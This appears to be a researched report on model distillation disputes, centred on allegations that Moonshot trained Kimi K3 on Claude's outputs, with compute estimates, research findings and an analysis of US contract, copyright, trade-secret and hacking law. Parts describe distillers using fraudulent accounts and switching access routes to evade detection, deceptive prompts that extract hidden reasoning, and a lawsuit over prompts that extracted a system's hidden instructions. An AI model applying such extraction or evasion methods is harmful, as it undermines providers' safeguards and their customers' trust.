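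The papers give unusually direct evidence. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to make such plans.

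The researchers report this themselves, so there is little doubt that they collected answers from other models and used them to train the models they describe. But the papers cover particular experiments, mostly with smaller models and older teachers. Alibaba's paper doesn't show that the company distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, or that answers from GPT-4 went into its main commercial models. A published method also doesn't show whether the researchers used disguised accounts.

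The other documents are weaker evidence of what anyone trained. A patent shows that a company found a way to automate distillation, and a job advertisement shows that it wanted to hire people to prepare the data. Either could concern distillation from the company's own models. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

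The sample also leans towards people who were willing to publish. A lab hiding its use of Claude would be unlikely to describe it in a paper, so the review can show that the practice is common but not how much of it is secret. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the stronger models.

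## How much distillation contributed: the Kimi K3 dispute

A developer's admission that it trained on another model's answers, as in the papers Reuters reviewed, doesn't show how much those answers improved the new model. People have argued about this most over Kimi K3. The White House says Moonshot distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. Some of K3's early reviewers, including an OpenAI employee, think distillation cannot explain most of its abilities.

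### The accusation and the evidence for it

The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fable 5 returned to public use on July 1, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot said only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed better overall.

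On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale, and that the platform switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called this "a heist".

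Kratsios asserted in his post that K3's developer had accessed Fable, collected its answers and used them in training, but he did not say how much they improved K3. He published no logs or examples and did not say where his information came from. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions could follow if proof emerged.

SiliconANGLE explained the alleged method as learning from the teacher's full probabilities for each word, but Moonshot would have received only text from Fable.

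Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), supports part of the accusation. It attributes to Moonshot over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the answers for training. But the report describes these campaigns as targeting Opus, the tier of Claude models below Fable. The only attempt to distill Fable it describes came from Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because of its safeguards.

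Anthropic has therefore not publicly confirmed the most specific part of Kratsios's claim. The government may have had information that Anthropic lacked or left out. Kratsios may also have named Fable when the evidence concerned Claude more generally.

### What fifteen days could supply

Moonshot denies the accusation. One of its employees, Randy Xian, ridiculed it on X: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and cites AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" because officials had not justified them.

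China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument about timing on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the American claims lack any evidence and ignore the "extremely short interval" between the releases of Chinese and American models. It added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Nvidia, for one, has done so, but that has no bearing on how Moonshot trained K3.

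Xian is right that nobody could build K3 from scratch in fifteen days. Its training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so Moonshot must have begun pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, well before July. Fine-tuning an existing model on new examples is much quicker.

A rough calculation shows how much quicker. Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges over three months averages 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 3.75 million exchanges in fifteen days, or about 19 billion tokens if each exchange had 5,000. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and K3 uses about 50 billion of its parameters for any one token. One pass through the data would therefore take

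$$6 \times (50 \times 10^{9}) \times (19 \times 10^{9}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. A thousand chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about four hours. Even at a tenth of that speed they would need less than two days.

Fifteen days was therefore long enough to collect a useful set of answers from Fable and fine-tune K3 on them. But it would have left little time for the long reinforcement learning that usually follows, and Moonshot also had to finish K3 in time to run the benchmarks it published on July 16. Training on Fable's answers this late might have improved K3's coding or the style of its answers, but is very unlikely to have supplied most of its ability.

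The timing argument does not refute the broader claim that K3 learned from Claude. Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of collecting over 3.4 million exchanges. If the later 23 million were spread evenly over May, June and July, about 19 million of them came before K3's launch. Moonshot could also have saved answers from Fable before the June withdrawal, although nobody has publicly alleged that.

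### How much credit reviewers gave to distillation

Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, tried K3 before Kratsios made his accusation. Ball wrote, "I don't think its performance can be explained away by distillation". In coding sessions, Ball found K3 about as good as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. Ball had no commercial reason to flatter K3, since OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but had used the model only a little.

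OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more guarded. He told Bloomberg that K3 was "pretty good" and that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Because he was talking about OpenAI's models, his comment neither supports nor weakens the claim about Fable. The campaign that OpenAI later linked to Moonshot peaked after K3's launch, too late to explain the model's first scores.

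Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*, written before the weights came out. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly explains part of K3's capability, but nowhere near all of it. K3 is also much larger than earlier open models, and larger models are generally more capable. A preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so K3 made no sudden jump that distillation would have to explain.

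This is good evidence that nothing unusual happened with K3, but weaker evidence that distillation contributed little. If earlier Chinese models also learned from American ones, as Anthropic alleges, distillation helped set the trend, and a model on that trend could have benefited from distillation as much as its predecessors did.

Comparing the models at each stage of training may be more informative. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the quality of K3's pre-training from the mathematics it could do without writing out steps. He placed it about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind the best American models. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is closer to those models in post-training, partly because of distillation. Claude's answers would probably help most at that stage, but good reinforcement learning would also narrow the gap.

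Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, tried to explain only why K3's benchmark scores were unusually high. Leech attributed 15% of the excess to distillation from Claude, 25% to optimising for benchmarks and 20% to cheating on tests. Leech assigned only 3 of the 15 points for distillation to imitating Claude's text, and the other 12 to using American models to grade Moonshot's synthetic data or choose the best of several answers from Moonshot's own model. Leech says these figures are guesses.

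Moonshot credits its own engineering for K3. Only 16 of the model's 896 expert sub-networks process any one token, which makes such a large model affordable to run. Moonshot also redesigned how information moves along the text and between layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes the model's efficiency to these changes and notes that Moonshot published two of them as papers with code, so others can test them. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that a detailed technical report came out alongside the weights on July 27.

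The company says K3 turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But that figure reflects both the new design and "refined training and data recipes". Any answers from Claude would be part of the data, so some of the gain could come from distillation.

### Counting the tokens

Neither Anthropic nor the government has said how much text Moonshot collected. If the 3.4 million exchanges reported in February averaged 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens.

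Seventeen billion tokens is tiny next to a pre-training run. It is 0.04% of the 45 trillion tokens on which Thinking Machines trained Inkling, a model with about a third as many parameters as K3.

The comparison with post-training data is more telling, because a developer would use the answers in post-training. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, puts the set of example answers for the open model Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens. Moonshot's alleged collection would be nearly as large.

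The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table adds a low figure of 1,000, in case most of an exchange was the customer's prompt rather than Claude's answer.

| Tokens per exchange | 3.4 million exchanges, reported in February | 23 million exchanges, May to July |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 billion | 23 billion |
| 5,000 | 17 billion | 115 billion |
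| 25,000 | 85 billion | 575 billion |

The low figure may be realistic for programming. A model working on a large project rereads the same files at each step, so an exchange can contain thousands of tokens that Claude did not write. A student model normally learns to predict only the tokens the teacher wrote.

Using the longer exchanges, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, most of them MiniMax's. Lambert thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but still would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training abilities. Answers from some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse, and finding out which ones help is a research problem. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect.

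Collecting the answers is also cheap. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens, so 17 billion tokens would cost $850,000. Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May. A company with that much money would find the answers worth buying even if they helped only slightly, so the size of the collection is poor evidence that they helped a lot.

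Lambert suggests that Chinese labs also buy Claude's outputs because they have trouble getting enough chips to generate synthetic data with their own models. Using an American company's service gives them access to its chips. Some of what they gain from Claude may therefore be computing power, and they could have generated the same data themselves with an equally good model and enough chips.

### How much ability imitation can transfer

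Early research suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks rare in the training data. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy.

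Two years later, training on reasoning traces gave very different results. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini. The model's score on 30 problems from an American mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it generate longer reasoning.

A thousand worked solutions cannot teach much new mathematics. Qwen had probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length and check its steps. The student models of 2023 were smaller, had weaker pre-training and learned mainly from finished answers. So a small amount of a teacher's text can greatly improve a strong student, but much of the resulting ability comes from the student's own pre-training.

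Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tries to express the benefit of distillation as a saving in computing power in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay starts with the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its own R1. Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the 17 billion estimated for Moonshot. The table gives each model's scores on a mathematics contest (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

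| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On GPQA, the distilled models reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, the same models' scores would have taken more than a hundred times as much. This gap suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, and that estimates of how much it contributed depend heavily on the benchmark.

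Epoch AI therefore looked for broader comparisons but found only rough ones. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

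The essay's weak guess from this is that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation reduced the compute needed fourfold, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a factor of two and a half. That would be a large contribution, but a lab would still have to close the remaining gap in other ways.

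The estimate is not specific to Moonshot, and the student models used to produce it differ from K3. Small students lose the most in the table, but K3 may be as large as some of its alleged teachers. Mowshowitz puts 2.8 trillion parameters at the upper end of plausible sizes for Claude Opus. Moonshot also had to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the computing in that stage goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace.

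Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that distillation works, reports stronger effects. Anthropic says in its September report that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and similar skills with fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected. The report gives no scores and doesn't describe the student models, so outsiders can't compare the result with K3.

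### When the student beats the teacher

A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. In the test, models had to find and exploit real security flaws in ten scenarios, including one that had allowed attackers to take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so no model could have memorised the solutions.

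Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which GLM was allegedly distilled. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The newer Opus 4.7 did better than GLM. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models in general, and Opus may have lost points by refusing to attack.

According to Mowshowitz, K3 also ranked first on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding (the design of what users see on a website), ahead of Fable 5, the model it was allegedly distilled from.

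Plain imitation can't easily explain such results, but a student model that achieves them may still have gained much of its ability from distillation. It can begin by copying its teacher and then improve through reinforcement learning, or it can learn from several teachers with different strengths. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

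The opposite pattern, in which a student model is weak exactly where its teacher refuses to help, would be better evidence of dependence. A security researcher who posts as s1r1us found that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of a private set of hacking tests, although K3 is strong at ordinary programming. One person replied that Fable's refusals might have left K3 with few hacking examples to learn from, but thought weaker reasoning was the more likely cause.

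The evidence for the refusal theory is thin. On another private security test, K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5. GLM 5.1 was good at the same kind of task, even though Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled Claude too. Anthropic also found that distillation can pass on dangerous hacking skills even when the collected answers contain little about hacking. If so, a teacher's refusals need not leave a gap in the student's skills.

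### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Moonshot could measure Claude's contribution directly by repeating K3's post-training from the same pre-trained weights and changing only the part that came from Claude. Replacing Claude's answers with the same number of answers to the same questions from another source, such as Moonshot's own best earlier model, would be a fairer test than removing them, which would also reduce the amount of training data. If Moonshot had also used Claude as a grader, it would have to replace the grades too. It would then repeat the reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing and test both versions on new problems. Repeating the experiment several times would show how much scores vary by chance.

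Even then, there might be no single percentage to report. Suppose Dunlin, the invented developer, has built a larger model and trained it on answers from its rival Larch. It also trains the other three combinations and gets these scores:

| | Without Larch's answers | With Larch's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old, smaller model | 50 | 58 |
| New, larger model | 62 | 75 |

The total gain is 25 points. Larch's answers add 8 points to the old model but 13 to the new one, because a larger model can make better use of them. Larch could fairly say that Dunlin's new model would be 13 points worse without its answers, and Dunlin that its larger model adds 17 points once both versions have those answers. Together the two claims come to 30 points, 5 more than the total gain. A percentage breakdown like Leech's assumes that the effects of each cause add up to the total, which isn't the case here.

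Claude could also have influenced K3 through earlier models. If K2.5 learned from Claude and then wrote some of K3's training data, removing Claude's own answers from that data would leave this influence in place. To remove it, Moonshot would also have to replace K2.5's answers, or first retrain K2.5 without Claude's answers. A complete test takes more work the longer a developer has reused its own models' outputs.

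The narrower claim about Fable would be much easier to test. Moonshot presumably saved checkpoints of K3 during training. An independent inspector could take the last one from before July 1 and run it on the same benchmarks as the finished model. If the scores were nearly the same, Fable's answers from those fifteen days could have contributed only a little. If the finished model scored much higher, the inspector would need to look at what Moonshot added in July, since reinforcement learning could also have raised the scores. The inspector would also have to confirm the checkpoint's date and ask about any answers collected from Fable before June 12.

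Anthropic could do a different experiment without Moonshot's help. It could fine-tune the published weights of Kimi K2.5 on the answers in its logs, then fine-tune a second copy on the same number of answers from an open model. The difference between the two copies' scores would indicate how much Claude's answers can improve a model of that kind, and Anthropic could publish the scores without revealing its customers' conversations. K2.5 may already have learned from Claude, though, which would make the measured benefit too small. Anthropic would still need Moonshot's training records to find out how much of that benefit K3 received.

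## Contracts, licences and intellectual property law

Anthropic could ask an American court to make Moonshot hand over its training records, but it would first need a legal claim. Breach of contract is the most promising, because anyone who opens an account with Anthropic accepts terms that forbid using Claude to train a competing model. Copyright is much weaker, mainly because a model's answers may belong to nobody. No AI lab is publicly known to have sued another over distillation, so predictions about such a case rely on court decisions in other areas, such as web scraping, insurance quotes and video games.

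### What the terms of service forbid

The three big American labs all forbid customers to build rival models with their services. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, forbid using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid businesses to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to "develop models that compete with the Services".

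The three companies also forbid reverse engineering, or working out how a product is built by studying it. Google's clause is the most specific about models, since it bars attempts to "extract or replicate any component of the Services" and gives model weights as an example. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI defined reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version of the agreement in force since January 1, 2026.

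None of these clauses defines what counts as competing. Toner told senators that people largely accept distillation by academics as long as the resulting models don't compete commercially. Anthropic's consumer terms are stricter and list training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" among competing uses, which could cover a student's spam filter. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly let business customers train models that sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute or sell the models.

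A lab that only wants to examine a rival's model has more freedom. Paying for Claude, asking it thousands of questions and comparing its answers with another model's is not, by itself, building a competing product. But OpenAI's consumer terms forbid collecting answers automatically, so running the same test through an individual's ChatGPT account would breach them. They also forbid bypassing protective measures, which would cover using deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. An investigator who downloads Kimi's weights and runs them locally needs no account and accepts no terms of service.

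### Whom the terms bind

A contract binds only the parties to it. An employee who signs up under a false name has still agreed to the terms, and if the employee was acting for a lab, the contract normally binds the lab too. Anthropic's terms incorporate its policy on supported countries, so a customer who opens an account for use in China breaches the terms as soon as they send a prompt.

Contract claims are harder to bring when access is bought through a reseller. Suppose Dunlin, the invented lab, buys access to Larch's model from a reseller to train a competing model, and Larch's terms are like Anthropic's. The reseller has broken those terms by reselling without approval and by supporting Dunlin's attempt to train a competitor, but Dunlin may never have accepted them. Larch could argue that the reseller was acting as Dunlin's agent, but that is difficult to show if the reseller bought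 access in bulk and served thousands of other customers. Larch could also sue Dunlin for inducing the reseller to break its contract. California law allows such claims, but Larch would have to prove that Dunlin knew of the contract and meant to cause the breach.

Larch would have an even weaker contract claim against a lab that bought saved conversations or trained on ones users had posted. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defined "Output" as responses to the customer's own input, so even a lab with an OpenAI account could have argued that the ban on training did not cover other people's transcripts.

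A developer that trains on the outputs of an intermediate model has usually made no promise about that model to the owner of the original teacher model. Even if Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, Thinking Machines probably didn't breach any contract with Anthropic by training Inkling on Kimi's answers.

### What a breach is worth

Even if Anthropic proved a breach, its contract would limit the damages. The terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with no exception for training a competing model. If Moonshot collected 17 billion tokens at Fable's price, the cap would be about $850,000. If the operators paid with stolen cards, they could argue that the cap is zero because they paid no fees.

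The cap may not apply to fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury that breaches an independent legal duty, but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. Anthropic would therefore want to prove that the operators deceived it to get their accounts, not just that they broke a promise about how they would use the answers.

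OpenAI protected itself better. Its May 2025 business agreement let it claim lost profits from a customer who broke the restrictions on use, and lifted the 12-month cap for wilful misconduct. Its consumer terms cap only OpenAI's own liability. But to recover lost profits, OpenAI would have to show that the copying reduced its sales, and therefore that its answers improved the rival's model. This is the question of contribution again, probably the hardest element of a contract claim for a provider that can identify the customer.

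OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a claim over distillation could exist without the public knowing. Chinese courts enforce many foreign arbitration awards under an international convention, but they can refuse if the losing party never agreed to arbitrate. A customer who bought access through a reseller would argue exactly that. The two companies can also ask a court to order an end to the conduct, but such an order would have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

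A distiller could also raise two defences under American law. The first is that federal copyright law overrides the contract. In May 2024 another California judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data for scraping posts, largely because X was using state law to control the copying of material that belonged to its users. Anthropic's position is somewhat similar, because its terms give customers the rights to Claude's answers, although X's posts were public and Claude answers only customers. The second defence is that a ban on building competing products is an unlawful restraint of trade. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court told judges to weigh such restraints between businesses case by case instead of striking them all down.

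### Open-weight licences

The maker of an open-weight model licenses it in advance to everyone who downloads the weights. Most of the main licences now allow developers to train other models on the outputs, but they differ on what those developers must disclose.

| Models and licence | Training other models on the outputs | Attribution and naming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (MIT licence) | Allowed, and DeepSeek says this includes distillation | Keep the notice when passing on the weights |
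| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT licence) | Allowed | Very large commercial products must display "Kimi K2.5" |
| Most open Qwen models (Apache 2.0 licence) | Allowed | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba's own licence) | Allowed | If the new model is distributed, display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 (Meta's own licences) | Allowed | If the new model is distributed, display "Built with Llama" and begin its name with "Llama" |
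| Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 (Google's own terms) | Allowed, but Google's restrictions on use extend to the student | Pass the terms on and mark changed files |
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0 licence) | Allowed | Keep notices and mark changed files |

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and added a naming rule, under which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B should have had "Llama" at the start of its name.

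Under Google's older Gemma terms, a distilled model counts as a "Model Derivative" if its developer trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma. The developer must then pass on Google's list of forbidden uses, even though the new model contains none of Gemma's weights.

It is unclear how far licence conditions like Llama's reach. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the owner of open-source software could enforce attribution conditions through copyright. Unlike that software, which people wrote, a model's weights are calculated by an automated process, and no American appeals court has decided whether anyone owns copyright in them. If nobody does, the licence is only a contract, and it would not bind a developer who found a collection of Llama's answers on the web and never accepted Meta's terms.

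### Composer 2

A dispute in March 2026 tested the Kimi licence. On March 19 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, released Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Within a day or so, a developer found an identifier in Cursor's traffic that began "kimi-k2p5-rl". A Moonshot employee posted that Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's and asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence, then deleted the post.

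Kimi K2.5's licence allows anyone to modify and sell the model. The one added condition is that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. According to news reports, Cursor's revenue is over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold. Composer 2's interface did not display the name.

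Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model, and that Cursor was complying with the licence through its arrangement with the company that ran the model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, said it was a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

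The dispute ended without a lawsuit or a finding of breach. A licensor can waive a condition or replace it with a separate agreement. Moonshot's statement suggests it did one of these, but the companies have not published the terms. The remaining complaint was about a lack of candour, as it was with Huawei's Pangu.

### Whether anyone owns a model's answers

To sue for copyright infringement over distillation, a lab must first show that somebody owns the copyright in its model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright requires a human author, in a case where the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute, but the US Copyright Office says prompts alone are generally not enough. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*,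 asks whether distillation can be theft if nobody can own the copyright in the outputs.

If an answer did have a human author, it would more likely be the customer who wrote a detailed prompt than the lab that built the model. OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in the output to the user, and Google says it won't claim ownership of what its models generate. Anthropic assigns its rights only "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". It could therefore argue that it kept its rights in answers collected by a distiller who broke the terms, but the clause covers its interest "if any", and it may have none.

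Ownership is the hardest element of a copyright claim to prove. Copying would be easier to prove, because a distiller has to save the model's answers and train on them. The case would then depend on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

### The ROSS Intelligence ruling

The nearest decided case on that point involves ROSS Intelligence, a now-closed start-up whose legal search engine was meant to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused ROSS a licence and that ROSS had then acted in bad faith by obtaining the content through another company, LegalEase. ROSS trained its search tool on legal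 questions and answers supplied by LegalEase.

In 2025 the trial court, the District of Delaware, found that LegalEase's questions had copied original wording from thousands of the headnotes, rather than taking it from the judgments themselves, which nobody owns. ROSS argued that users never saw the headnotes, because its system turned them into numerical data. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court rejected this defence and held that the case differed from earlier ones, such as *Google v. Oracle*, that had allowed hidden copying of computer code.

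On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

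Many of the facts in the Thomson Reuters case resemble an allegation of distillation, because a company that could not get permission bought material through an intermediary and used it to train a competing product. The ruling would help anyone who owned Claude's answers, if they had an owner. But Thomson Reuters won because human editors had written the headnotes, and Anthropic has no equivalent author for Claude's answers.

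The ruling has other limits. ROSS's tool found existing passages and did not write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, although lawyers expect both sides in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It also came on appeal from a partial judgment, before any trial.

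Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A distiller would rely on the same doctrine, because a short sorting function or the steps of a standard proof can be written in only a few ways. Much of what labs allegedly collected might therefore be unprotected even if a person had written it.

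### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can protect information that has no author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must show that the information has value because others don't know it, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that somebody obtained or used it wrongfully. Under the statute, misrepresentation is an improper means of obtaining a secret, but reverse engineering and independent discovery are not.

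In a trade secret claim, disguised accounts look like misrepresentation, so the harder element to prove is that the outputs are secret. A provider sends its model's outputs to millions of customers and does not require them to keep those outputs confidential. Anthropic's commercial terms class the outputs as the customer's confidential information. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether outputs collected in bulk can be trade secrets.

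Toner suggested that trade secret law might offer a way around this. A lab's training data can be a trade secret, so a rival that used distillation to recreate the data might have acquired the secret by improper means. The nearest decided case, *Compulife v. Newman*, gives this theory some support. Compulife offered individual life-insurance quotes free on its website but kept the underlying database private. Its competitors hired someone who used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single one. In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitors.

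Compulife's quotes came straight from its database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it. Claude's answers are newly written and seldom reproduce the examples that Anthropic trained it on. A distiller ends up with a new dataset that may be just as useful but isn't a copy of Anthropic's.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because OpenAI encrypts it, which is good evidence that the company tries to keep it secret. A distiller could reply that once it got the model to write out its reasoning, the text was an ordinary output, which the terms assign to the customer. The provider would answer that the customer got the text only by breaking those same terms.

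In a similar dispute in 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. It accused Pathway of posing as a medical professional and using prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. The complaint was about the instructions, not about training on the system's answers, but a lab could frame a claim about probing its model in a similar way.

### Computer misuse

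The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". According to Just Security, it may fit distillation better than trade-secret law does, because the operators used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions.

Breaking a provider's terms of service is not enough to violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for an improper purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers could make the same argument.

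The argument fails once the provider has shut the customer out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook sent a start-up a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. The start-up switched addresses to keep using the site, and a federal appeals court held that its access after the letter was unauthorised. Distillers allegedly did much the same by replacing accounts that Anthropic had banned. To use the precedent against a lab, Anthropic would have to prove that the lab itself knew it had lost permission. A formal letter to Moonshot would make this much easier. Access with a stolen API key is a simpler case, since the thief never had permission.

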